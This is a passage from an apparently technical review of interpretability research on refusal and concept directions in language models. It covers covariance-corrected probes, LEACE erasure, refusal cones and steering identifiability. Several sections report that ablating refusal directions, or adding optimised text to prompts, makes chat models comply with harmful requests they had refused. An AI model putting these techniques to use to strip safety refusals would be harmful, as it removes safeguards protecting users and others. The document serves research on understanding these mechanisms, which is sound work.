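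Matching a displacement to a probe requires an inner product, a way of measuring lengths and angles. The ordinary dot product pairs each displacement with the probe that has the same numbers. The inner product ⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀΣ⁻¹v, where Σ is the within-class covariance, instead pairs the displacement (2, 1) with the probe (0.5, 4). Someone who says that one direction both detects and causes refusal has therefore assumed an inner product, usually without mentioning it.

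Yao and colleagues apply this to Arditi and colleagues' experiments on refusal. Adding the raw mean difference uses it as a displacement, so its length matters. Ablation normalises the same vector, so only the line it spans matters, and then uses a dot product to measure how much of an activation lies along that line. Both operations are legitimate, but Yao and colleagues object to presenting their success as evidence about a single object, because the two operations rely on different assumptions.

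The dot product is arbitrary in some parts of a network. Attention compares a *query* vector from one token with a *key* vector from another, and applying any invertible transformation to the queries doesn't change the comparison if the keys are transformed to compensate. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles between queries have no fixed meaning. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) showed the same problem in image classifiers by stretching their internal representations and adjusting the rest of the network to compensate. The networks still computed the same function, but the cosines between representations changed, and so did which images were nearest neighbours.

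The residual stream has less of this freedom. The transformation of queries and keys doesn't affect it, and most current transformers rescale activations by their length before each attention and MLP step. Unlike a rotation, a stretch changes these lengths, so later weights generally can't compensate for it. This is a reasonable argument for using the ordinary dot product in the residual stream, but unrelated concepts could still have large cosines in such a network.

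The choice can even reverse the sign of a cosine. If we add a second displacement, (2, −1), to the example, its cosine with (2, 1) is 0.6. Whitening turns the two into (1, −2) and (1, 2), whose cosine is −0.6.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines why training Qwen2.5 models on harmless reasoning problems made them comply with more harmful requests. Zhu and colleagues computed one direction from correct and incorrect reasoning and another from refusals and compliant answers, then compared the two after whitening. The cosines were negative through the middle and later layers of both the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models, averaging about 0.13 in magnitude. Zhu and colleagues infer that better reasoning pushes activations away from safety.

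They also measured how far training moved activations along the safety direction in the layers they considered most relevant to safety. In the larger model, the movement was away from safety in every such layer. In the smaller one, it was towards safety in some layers and away in others, and averaged close to zero, even though the whitened cosine was negative in all of them. The direct measurement is better evidence of what training did than the whitened cosine is.

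### Erasing a concept with two vectors

To remove a concept from an activation, an edit must measure how much of the concept the activation contains, then move the activation by the right amount. Directional ablation uses one vector for both steps. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues worked out what happens when the two steps can use different vectors.

Their starting point is a theorem about when a concept has become invisible to linear classifiers. No such classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, the groups have the same average. Many edits achieve this, including ablating the mean difference. LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the edit that does so while changing the activations least on average, without knowing which group any text belongs to. It whitens the activations, removes the concept's direction by an ordinary perpendicular projection, and undoes the whitening.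 For two groups, these steps simplify to

h → h − Δμ · [w·(h − m)] / (w·Δμ)

where w is the Fisher discriminant and m is the average of all the activations. LEACE reads with the filter and writes with the pattern.

In the example, w·Δμ = 5. An activation that differs from the overall average by (2, 0) has a score of 0.5 × 2 = 1, so LEACE subtracts a fifth of Δμ, or (0.4, 0.2). Ablating the mean difference, measured from the same centre, would subtract (1.6, 0.8), four times as much. Most of this larger change comes from ordinary variation in the first coordinate, which ablation removes as if it were part of the concept because it contributes to the dot product with Δμ. The mean squared size of the change over all activations is 2.25 for LEACE and 4.5 for ablation, although both bring the gap between the group averages to zero.

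Ablating the discriminant is the worst option here. Activations hardly vary in that direction, so ablating it changes them very little and leaves 83% of the gap between the group averages. A new linear probe could still separate the groups with an AUROC of about 0.75. A researcher who ablated the best probe and saw no change in behaviour might conclude that the model doesn't use the concept, even though most of the gap remained.

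Like EleutherAI's edit for known labels, LEACE is the smallest edit under every inner product, so unlike cosines and ablation, it does not depend on which inner product the researcher chooses. It still depends on the covariance estimated from the researcher's texts, so a different contrast set would yield a different edit.

### A geometry from the vocabulary

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) is the most ambitious attempt to show that the inner product can come from the model itself. The paper studies the end of the network, where the model turns a final vector λ(x) for the text x into probabilities for the next word. Each word y has its own vector γ(y), and its probability is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)).

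Training depends only on the model's output probabilities, so it doesn't determine the geometry of either set of vectors. If you multiply every word vector by an invertible matrix A and every text vector by (A⁻¹)ᵀ, the dot products between texts and words stay the same, and so do the probabilities. But the angles between two word vectors, or between two text vectors, can change almost arbitrarily.

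Park and colleagues look for an additional principle in what concepts mean. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Two concepts are *causally separable* if each can vary without the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The concepts English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable.

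A difference between word vectors, such as "queen" minus "king", acts as a probe on the text vector, predicting which of the two words the model will give a higher probability. A second vector, when added to the text vector, raises the probability of the female word without changing separable choices, such as the language. The probe corresponds to the filter in the microphone example, and the second vector corresponds to the pattern.

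A *causal inner product* is one that makes the word directions of any two separable concepts perpendicular. Park and colleagues prove that it converts each concept's probe into its displacement, so the same inner product links detection and steering. The theorem requires that, for each concept, the model has enough other separable concepts to span the rest of the space, which means 4,095 more in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

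Nobody can list that many, so Park and colleagues also assume that a random vocabulary word's score for one concept is uncorrelated with its score for any separable concept. For example, learning that the word is French shouldn't reveal whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption connects the inner product to the covariance of the word vectors, which anyone with the model can calculate. In practice, researchers use the inverse of that covariance. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), for example, whitens the word vectors with it to test how independently a model represents different languages.

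Even with these assumptions, the inner product isn't unique, and the inverse covariance is one convenient choice among many. In d dimensions, a symmetric matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries, while making d concepts mutually perpendicular imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions. That leaves d free numbers (4,096 in a model of that width), which set the length assigned to each concept's direction. The assumption about random words narrows down which directions are perpendicular but doesn't constrain these lengths. This hardly matters for the d concepts themselves, since their probes convert to the same displacements whatever the lengths. For a concept that mixes several of them, both the angles and the displacement depend on the lengths chosen.

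The forum post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* examined this work and a follow-up on categories and hierarchies of concepts. It reports that the perpendicular directions they describe appear practically everywhere, even where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, so near-zero cosines are consistent with a causal inner product but are weak evidence for it.

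Refusal fits this theory poorly. It isn't a contrast between two words, and the directions that control it come from the middle of the network, several layers before the model compares anything with the word vectors. The causal inner product might still offer a principled geometry for the last layer, but extending it to a refusal direction at layer 12 or 14 would require showing that it makes sense there too.

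### Normalisation changes the direction too

Several common forms of normalisation change the direction, although papers often describe normalisation as a technical detail. Some of these forms are covariance corrections but are not called that.

A researcher who standardises the activations divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before fitting a probe. In the example, dividing by the within-group standard deviations turns Δμ into (1, 2), just as whitening does, because the coordinates vary independently. The researcher then needs to convert the result back to the original coordinates. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* and *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* both divide their probe weights by the standard deviations before comparing them with mean differences. A researcher who skipped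 this step and applied (1, 2) to the original activations would be using a direction 37° from the mean difference and 19° from the discriminant, and could not justify it as either.

Real coordinates don't vary independently, and standardising them gives a result that depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the example by 45° gives both coordinates a variance of 2.125 within each group, so standardising divides them by the same number and doesn't change the direction of the mean difference. The rotation has no effect on a model whose weights rotate too, yet standardising would correct the direction only before the rotation. Full whitening would correct it in both cases.

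Some researchers instead rescale each vector to length one before averaging, so that a few very long ones can't dominate. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) does this with the differences between matched pairs. If one pair differs by (3, 0) and another by (0, 1), the ordinary average points about 18° from the first axis, while the average of the rescaled differences points 45° from it. The better choice depends on whether length reflects the strength of the concept or something irrelevant. The paper measures length both with the ordinary dot product and with Park and colleagues' covariance of word vectors, and the two measures can give different averages.

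Differences in scale between models also cause problems when researchers copy settings from one to another. Within-group variance is much smaller in Sadeghi and Becker's Llama model than in their Gemma model. Setting λ = 1 would make λ about a hundred times the average variance in Llama, which gives a direction close to the mean difference, but only a tiny fraction of the average in Gemma, which applies almost the full correction. Sadeghi and Becker therefore express λ as a multiple of each model's average variance. Steering strength is also hard to transfer between models. At the layers they studied, a typical activation had a length of about 10 in Llama and 40,000 in Gemma. They scaled each push to the length of the activation, but a strength that worked in the other models still disturbed Gemma's output about a hundred times as much as intended.

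### What happens when researchers correct the direction

In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether accounting for covariance can remove a known nuisance. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, and sorted the instructions into five topic groups. They then built two training sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

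The method starts with the average activation for the target concept minus the average over all the concepts. For every direction, it compares the spread of the target's activations with the spread of the other concepts' activations, measuring both from the same centre. It then projects the mean difference onto the small set of directions in which the target's spread exceeds the others' by the most. Unlike the Fisher discriminant, which reduces the weight of a direction gradually, this method keeps some directions and discards the rest.

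With the skewed topics, the unprojected mean difference had a cosine of 0.849 with the planted topic direction, so it was largely a topic vector. Its steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306. The projected direction had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction, and its score fell by 12%, to 0.543. Removing the known topic direction gave a score of 0.583, so the projection achieved most of the possible improvement without being told the topics.

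This is good evidence for the complaint about mean differences and for a remedy, but not for the Fisher discriminant in particular. If nearly all of a group's texts share a topic, topic varies little within that group, so the group's own covariance gives little reason to discount it. The other concepts' texts can reveal how topic varies, but using them makes the direction for one concept depend on which other concepts the researcher happened to include.

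The projection also helped in ordinary use, where it beat all six rival steering methods on all four benchmarks in each of three models. On AxBench, it scored 75% to 151% higher than the plain mean difference. Part of the gain came from tuning the method separately for each concept. With one fixed setting, its AxBench score in Gemma-2-9B dropped from 0.84 to 0.70, still well above the mean difference's 0.48. On a test of personality traits, the fixed setting scored 76.5, slightly below the mean difference's 77.2. Prompting the model to express the concept still worked best on AxBench.

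Covariance correction has been less informative about refusal. In *Compositional Unalignment*, Lee, Shu and Xiong (2026) compared standard ways of finding a direction in models that take both images and text. They tested the methods on the same data, using requests in which neither the picture nor the question is harmful alone. The Fisher discriminant and the covariance-corrected mass-mean probe recognised the harmful combinations with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.83 for the plain mean difference, but they gave no more control over refusal. Ablating any of these three directions affected refusals about as little as ablating random ones, while some methods that remove several directions at once mainly made the models incoherent.

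Using the pairing between examples didn't change this. Each harmful combination had matched versions with a harmless image, a harmless question or both. Averaging the paired differences gives the same direction as comparing the pooled groups, apart from sampling error, and it recognised harm equally well. With the mix of matched versions that Lee and colleagues used, that direction contains the effect of combining image and question, plus three-fifths of the separate effect of each. To cancel the separate effects, one has to subtract the change the image makes with the harmless question from the change it makes with the harmful one.

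The corrected probes fail under ablation partly because of how the method works. A Fisher discriminant tends to lie along directions in which activations vary little, so ablating it barely changes the activations. In the worked example, the within-group standard deviation is 0.55 along the discriminant and 1.80 along the mean difference. Lee and colleagues also found that, in their models, the variation along a direction predicted the effect of ablating it better than its AUROC did.

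## The view that refusal occupies a region of many directions

Researchers calculate both the mean difference and the Fisher discriminant from recorded activations, and only afterwards find out what the resulting direction does. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues instead specified what a refusal direction should do, then searched for vectors that do it. They found many, including some perpendicular to the mean difference, and concluded that refusal occupies whole regions of activation space.

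### Searching for directions by their effects

They require a refusal direction to have two properties. The probability of refusal should rise steadily with the amount of the direction added to the activations. Ablating the direction should make the model answer harmful requests that it previously refused, without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues ran similar tests on directions they had already computed, whereas here the two properties define what counts as a refusal direction.

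The search uses gradient descent, the same general method that trains language models, to adjust the direction while the model's weights stay fixed. It starts from a random vector and repeatedly makes the small change that lowers a score fastest. The score rises when adding the vector fails to induce refusal, when ablating it fails to stop refusal, and when the vector changes the model's answers to harmless requests.

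Adding a direction can be enough to make a model refuse even if the model can also refuse without it. In Llama-3 8B, ablating a direction trained only to induce refusal stopped refusals in about 20% of cases, compared with over 80% for directions trained both to induce refusal when added and to stop it when ablated.

On seven chat models, ablating the directions found this way suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the mean difference, with fewer side effects. Ablating the mean difference in Qwen2.5 14B lowered its TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.3, but ablating the new direction lowered it only to 67.9. Across the seven models, the loss on this test was about 40% smaller on average. Some of the drop that Arditi and colleagues saw on TruthfulQA probably came from content other than refusal in the mean difference, since a model can stop refusing without losing as much.

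### From one direction to a cone

Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for several directions at once. A *concept cone* is the set of all non-negative combinations of some perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N:

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

The cone is a single direction when it has one basis vector and a quarter of a plane when it has two. Requiring the basis vectors to be perpendicular keeps the search from returning several nearly identical directions.

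The earlier hypothetical model, which refuses when the first two coordinates add up to more than 1.2, has a two-dimensional cone. Harmful requests are at (1, 1) and harmless ones are at (0, 0). The cone's basis vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ablating any unit vector between these two from a harmful request leaves a coordinate sum of at most 1, so the model stops refusing. Adding 1.41 times the same vector to a harmless request gives a sum of at least 1.41, so the model refuses.

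This would not work with negative weights. The vector (0.71, −0.71) is perpendicular to (1, 1), so ablating it has no effect on a harmful request, and adding it to a harmless one leaves the sum at 0. If both weights were negative, adding the vector would make refusal less likely.

The team tested each cone by sampling 256 directions from it and measuring the effect of ablating each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. However, the weakest sampled directions lost much of their effect as the dimension grew, and the basis vectors, which lie at the edges of the cone, tended to fail first. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much less effective at five dimensions. Many directions in the larger cones therefore control refusal, but not all of them do.

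Within the Qwen2.5 family, the cones of smaller models deteriorated faster. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have room for more refusal directions because their residual streams are wider (5,120 dimensions in the 14B model and 1,536 in the 1.5B model). But even 1,536 dimensions have room for far more than five perpendicular directions, so width alone can't be the limit. The number of directions that the later layers respond to must also matter.

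A similar pattern appears for truth. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) asked models whether simple statements such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" were correct, then ablated directions sampled from truth cones. The table gives the average percentage of truthful answers that became untruthful.

| Model | 1 dimension | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 100 |
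| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 98.6 | 45.1 | 67.2 | 78.9 | 65.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.6 | 97.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100 | 100 | 53.7 | 43.1 | 27.1 |

The three larger models again support larger cones. For Qwen2.5 3B, the search probably missed a better two-dimensional cone than the one that scored 45.1%, because directions in the four-dimensional cone work 78.9% of the time and that cone contains many two-dimensional ones. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a cone of that size.

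*Minionese* (2026), a study of model safety across languages, reports an earlier decline for refusal. It measures how far apart harmful and harmless prompts lie along directions sampled from a cone. In all three of its models, the smallest separation was near zero by the time the cone had three dimensions. However, a direction that barely separates the prompts might still change the model's behaviour, which this test doesn't measure.

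### Could one signal produce a cone?

The hypothetical model has a cone even though it uses only one quantity, the sum of two coordinates. Real cones could arise in the same way. Suppose a model refuses according to the component of its activations along one unit vector β, and harmful requests differ from harmless ones only along β. The squared cosines between β and N perpendicular unit vectors sum to at most 1, so at least one of them is 1/N or less.

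Adding that vector raises the refusal signal by at most 1/√N as much as adding the same amount of β. Ablating it removes at most 1/N of the difference between harmful and harmless requests. With five dimensions, these limits are about 45% and 20%. A cone around a single signal would therefore be weakest at its edges and get weaker as dimensions were added, and its ability to suppress refusal would decline faster than its ability to induce it.

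Wollschläger and colleagues found all three patterns. In the Qwen2.5 models, nearly all the sampled directions induced refusal when added, even those from cones where ablating many of the directions had little effect. Finding a cone therefore doesn't rule out a single refusal signal, though this result doesn't establish that those models have one.

They also tested whether different directions in a cone do different things. In Gemma 2 2B, they compared the best result from several sampled directions with the best of the same number of randomly varied answers under one direction. Using several directions suppressed more refusals when there were few attempts, but random variation under one direction caught up as the number of attempts grew. The advantage of larger cones levelled off at four dimensions. So different directions seem to work on somewhat different requests, although the effect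 is modest.

A model's refusal directions need not be perpendicular. In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) used a self-organising map, a small grid of points fitted to a cloud of data. They proved that a map with a single point settles close to the data's average, so the mean difference is a special case of their method. With 16 points, they obtained a set of refusal directions, many of them moderately or strongly aligned with one another and with the mean difference. They argue that requiring directions to be perpendicular may exclude useful ones.

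### Perpendicular directions can still affect each other

If two directions are perpendicular, ablating one leaves the component along the other unchanged at that point in the network, but it can still change that component in later layers. Suppose the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second. An activation of (1, 1) then becomes (1, 1.5). If a researcher ablates the first coordinate before that layer, the activation stays at (0, 1), so the second coordinate is 1 instead of 1.5.

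Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the mean-difference direction, then ablated each of the two in turn. Ablating either one reduced the cosine similarity between later activations and the other direction. Two perpendicular directions may therefore be different places to intervene in the same chain of computation.

They therefore propose a stricter condition. Directions u and v are *representationally independent* if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer considered:

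cos(h, u) = cos(h after ablating v, u)

cos(h, v) = cos(h after ablating u, v)

Here h is the activation at a given layer. The ablation also applies at earlier layers, so the condition covers effects that build up through the network. The team penalized violations of this condition during the search, which makes the resulting directions approximately independent. They left the last tenth of the layers out of the penalty because enforcing independence so close to the output constrained the model's answers too much.

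The search produced a direction independent of the mean difference, then another independent of both, and so on until there were five. Ablating any one of them alone suppressed refusal far more than ablating a random direction. The later directions had less effect, perhaps because each search had more constraints or because the models have only a few such directions. Results varied a lot between runs, so the team trained five candidates at each step and kept the best.

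Wollschläger and colleagues then ablated several independent directions together in Gemma 2 2B. Each added direction increased the effect, though by less and less, and ablating four or more had a larger effect than ablating the mean difference. Ablating several mean differences from different layers together was no better than ablating one. They conclude that the independent directions correspond to distinct mechanisms.

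That conclusion goes beyond what the experiment shows. In the hypothetical model, ablating one coordinate leaves the other unchanged, but refusal depends on their sum. Suppose an especially harmful request is at (2, 2). Ablating one coordinate leaves a sum of 2, so the model still refuses, while ablating both brings the sum to 0 and stops the refusal. The effects accumulate even though there is only one decision rule. The experiment does show that refusal can draw on separate inputs, which the mean differences from different layers don't seem to capture.

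*Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) examined the newer Qwen3 models, which reason at length before answering. Its method trains a non-linear classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless requests and takes the directions along which the classifier's output changes most. Ablating one direction, found by either this method or the mean difference, suppressed much of the refusal in the two smaller models but little in the two larger ones. The cone search showed the same pattern, although Winninger lacked the computing power to run it on the largest model. In the larger models, ablating several directions had more effect than ablating one, while ablating random directions had none.

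A cone is a region in which removing any one direction is enough to stop refusal. In the larger Qwen3 models, removing a single direction was not enough, which suggests that several components support refusal and that the others keep working when one is removed. Most of the additional directions also failed to induce refusal when added. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the second direction induced some refusals but soon made the output incoherent, the third and fourth did almost nothing, and the fifth had no effect. Winninger leaves open whether these results reflect the structure of refusal or an implementation mistake.

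### Does the model use the directions that a search finds?

Wollschläger and colleagues needed examples of each model refusing and complying to score the directions in their search. They produced these target answers by adding or ablating the mean difference and optimised every direction on the same targets, so in effect they searched for other directions that reproduce what the mean difference does.

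They acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. A direction that made the model refuse in a different style would score poorly, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* finds distinct directions for different categories of refusal. Using the same targets is a weaker objection to the perpendicular directions themselves, because the targets specify only the wording of the answers, and vectors far from the mean difference can also produce that wording.

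A more worrying problem is that a search for directions with strong effects can find ones that play no part in the model's normal behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) analysed this problem for interchanges, in which a researcher replaces an activation's component along a direction with the corresponding component from another input.

Suppose the first coordinate varies between inputs but doesn't affect later layers, while the second is always 0 but would affect them if it changed. Two inputs are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Replacing the second input's component along (0.71, 0.71) with the first input's moves the second input to (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate changed, even though that coordinate was 0 for both inputs and the model never used it to distinguish them. The effect is largest along this direction, which mixes the two coordinates equally.

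The same arrangement can make ablation misleading. Ablating (0.71, 0.71) from (1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5), so the dormant coordinate takes a value that never occurs in ordinary use. If this value prevented refusal, the direction would pass the ablation test without being part of the model's refusal mechanism. The difference between the two inputs lies entirely along the unread coordinate, so ablating that difference would correctly have no effect. The penalty for changing answers to harmless requests limits this problem but doesn't eliminate it, since a direction could leave those answers unchanged and still prevent refusal of harmful requests through a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use.

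Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined how much of a learned direction's effect comes from the objective used to find it. In one example, they swapped activations between positive and negative film reviews in a small Qwen2.5 model. At the last point before the output, swapping only the component along one learned direction moved the model's preference between two answers three times as far as swapping the entire activation, so the rest of the activation must have pushed the other way. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained the direction to match the effect of a full swap instead of to produce as large an effect as possible.

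They also prove that, under certain conditions, an interchange along the mean difference has no such excess to a first approximation. Their experiments used interchanges in base models, so the numbers don't carry over to ablation in chat models. But the results raise the same possibility for edits trained to remove a behaviour, which might suppress the behaviour through a route the model doesn't use and leave the model's usual route intact.

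Wollschläger and colleagues found that inputs can affect one of their independent directions, since adding optimised text to harmful prompts can greatly weaken its presence in the activations. But because that text was found by a search, this is little evidence that the model uses the direction on ordinary requests. The evidence would be stronger if the direction's strength on ordinary harmful requests predicted which of them the model refuses.

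## The view that behaviour cannot single out a direction

Wollschläger and colleagues had to search for their extra refusal directions and found only a handful that were independent. Venkatesh and Kurapath claim more broadly that, for any concept, every vector that steers a model has infinitely many others that point in different directions and steer it equally well. If so, success at steering is poor evidence that a direction is the one the model uses.

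### The null-space argument

A quantity is *identifiable* if the available observations fix it uniquely. Two unknown numbers aren't identifiable from their sum, for example. For a steering vector v, the observations are the model's outputs for different prompts and steering strengths. Two vectors v and v′ are *observationally equivalent* if they always produce the same outputs:

F(h(x) + a·v) = F(h(x) + a·v′) for every prompt x and strength a

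F stands for everything the model computes between the steered layer and the output. Venkatesh and Kurapath count v and 2v as the same direction, since steering with 2v at half the strength has the same effect as steering with v. A direction is identifiable only if no other direction is equivalent to it.

Their proof replaces F with a linear approximation. A small push a·v changes the output by about a·Jv, where J is the *Jacobian*, a matrix with one row for each word in the vocabulary and one column for each dimension of the residual stream. Each entry measures how quickly a word's score rises as the activation moves along that dimension. If a vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

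J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so adding v₀ to the steering vector changes nothing. Neither does adding any multiple of v₀, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors. The vectors that J sends to zero make up its *null space*.

In a model with four words and three dimensions, the rows of J could be (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0). Steering with v = (2, 1, 0) then changes the four scores by 2, 1, 3 and 1, while v₀ = (1, 1, −1) changes none of them. Subtracting 3v₀ from v gives (−1, −2, 3), which changes the scores by the same amounts as v even though the two vectors are 119° apart (cosine −0.48).

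The equivalence doesn't extend to ablation, which also depends on how much of the activation lies along the direction. If the activation is (2, 1, 0), ablating v removes the activation's whole contribution to the scores, while ablating (−1, −2, 3) increases that contribution by 29%. Arditi and colleagues tested their refusal direction with both steering and ablation, so fewer other directions could match its effects than if they had tested steering alone.

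### Do language models have a null space?

Venkatesh and Kurapath take J to have about 50,000 rows and 4,000 columns. When a matrix has more rows than columns, its null space may contain only zero. In the example, changing the last entry of J from 0 to 0.1 leaves only zero in the null space, because v₀ then lowers the fourth score by 0.1. Venkatesh and Kurapath accept that J could have full rank and rely on its *effective rank*, the number of directions that change the output more than negligibly. The equivalence is then only approximate, and a large enough multiple of v₀ would have a visible effect.

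Good evidence supports this weaker version. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer passed on every direction to some extent, but typically passed on the strongest between a hundred and a million times as strongly as the weakest. The effective rank was 6.7 across all 32 layers together, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured the effect on next-word probabilities and found that the same model's output was sensitive to a median of about 47 effective directions out of 4,096.

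Such counts depend on the definition and the cutoff. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) fitted power laws to how strongly four models pass on different directions from the middle of the network to the last block. A power law falls smoothly, with no obvious boundary between directions that matter and those that don't. If the k-th direction were 1/k as strong as the first, a cutoff of 1% would leave about 100 directions, and a cutoff of 0.01%, which Venkatesh and Kurapath give as an example, would leave all 4,096.

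Their own estimates of the rank, 57 for Llama-3.1-8B and 139 for Qwen2.5-3B, come from how activations vary across 200 prompts, not from J. With 200 prompts, this method can't reveal more than 199 directions of variation in any model. A direction in which activations vary little may also still affect the output. When *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) scrambled a large set of low-variance directions, the model's behaviour changed immediately.

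The proof also requires v₀ to have no effect on any prompt, but J differs from prompt to prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the model's weights determine a null space common to all prompts, so collecting more data can't narrow the choice. But Shafran and Geva found that the sensitive directions vary with context. Suppose a second prompt in the toy model had a Jacobian that sent only multiples of (1, 0, 0) to zero. Only the zero vector would then have no effect on either prompt, so the two prompts together would determine v. A varied set of prompts could rule out many candidates in a real model too.

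### Steering with random perpendicular vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim on the chat versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each trait, they took the mean difference over 50 pairs of prompts, such as a request for a professional message and a request for a casual one. One version of the paper covers formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, and another covers formality, politeness and humour. Neither version covers refusal.

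For the main test, they drew random vectors v⊥ perpendicular to v and compared the texts the model wrote when steered with v and with v + v⊥. They scored each text from 0 to 1, using marker words and features of style. The table gives the difference in Cohen's d, which is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and they treated anything below 0.2 as negligible. The table also gives the score with v⊥ alone as a percentage of the score with v. The last column comes from a separate test on the next-word scores. It gives the change from adding v⊥ to v, divided by the change from replacing v with a random vector of the same length.

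| Model | Trait | v against v + v⊥ (Cohen's d) | v⊥ alone, relative to v | Ratio of changes in word scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Formality | 0.075 | 100.4% | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Politeness | 0.092 | 100.6% | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Humour | 0.072 | 100.5% | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Formality | 0.096 | 96.8% | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Politeness | 0.085 | 100.4% | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Humour | 0.119 | 95.9% | 0.64 |

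Venkatesh and Kurapath present the fourth column as support for their theory, but the two are hard to reconcile. If v⊥ were in the null space, steering with it alone would have no effect. Since v⊥ scores about as high as v, v would then have no measurable effect either. If v⊥ does steer the model by itself, it isn't in the null space, and the proof can't explain the result.

The most likely explanation is that the scores were already high without steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute the values above 100% to scores near the top of the scale. In a further test in Qwen, formality scores under v and v + v⊥ differed by less than 0.022. They describe this difference as under 2.5%, which suggests the scores were probably around 0.9. If a model already writes formally, any vector that has no effect on formality will seem to work. None of the paper's tables compares steering with no steering,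 which would have shown whether this explanation is right.

The perturbation may also have been too small to matter. In one version of the paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath chose its size so that v + v⊥ was about as long as v. Adding a perpendicular vector makes v longer, so only a small one meets this condition. For example, a perturbation 10% as long as v adds 0.5% to its length. In the other version, they added a vector of length one without reporting the length of v. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes earlier findings that models are robust to small changes in their activations, so a short random vector could have little effect even if a longer one would have a large effect.

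Random vectors of a reasonable size substantially affect a model's output. Shafran and Geva found that, across four models, the output was 90% more sensitive to mean differences than to random directions of the same length, so the random directions had just over half the effect.

A small Cohen's d doesn't establish equivalence. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, steering that raises the average from 0.60 to 0.64 has a d of only 0.1, but that doesn't make it equivalent to no steering. To establish equivalence, a researcher would choose the largest difference that counts as unimportant and show that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Averages can also hide large differences between prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that vectors from all seven prompt types it tested had the intended effect on average, but the effect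 varied widely between samples and was often the opposite.

When Venkatesh and Kurapath repeated the test with other topics, genres and safety-related prompts, d ranged from 0.21 to 0.63. They had set a threshold of 0.2, and d exceeded it in all 24 comparisons, including those on familiar prompts. They still interpret most of these differences as small enough to support equivalence.

The ratios in the last column are weak evidence too. Replacing v with a perpendicular vector of the same length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding that vector to v, so the ratio would be about 0.71 even in a model with no null space that responded equally to every direction. All three Qwen ratios are higher. The lowest Llama ratio, 0.49, is what one would expect if v moved the word scores about 1.8 times as much as a random vector, which is close to the advantage Shafran and Geva measured for mean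 differences.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared the mean difference with the first principal component, the direction of greatest variation. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their steering effects differed by less than 0.27 in Cohen's d. The two vectors may be equivalent, which the toy model shows is possible at such angles, or both may have failed to steer. The first explanation would make this stronger evidence, because the vectors are so far apart. Reversing each vector would have helped to distinguish the explanations, since a vector that steers should then push the other way.

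Comparing a vector with controls of equal length is more informative when the original vector clearly works. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) used vectors that make a model carry out simple word tasks. In Llama, the target task's vector had an effect of 0.824, while four comparison vectors had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In Qwen, the target vector's effect was 0.544 and a random vector's was 0.175, but three non-random comparison vectors reached 0.612 to 0.665. A random vector was therefore a poor substitute for the target vector in both models, but in Qwen other vectors worked as well as the target vector.

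### Eight hundred directions for writing code

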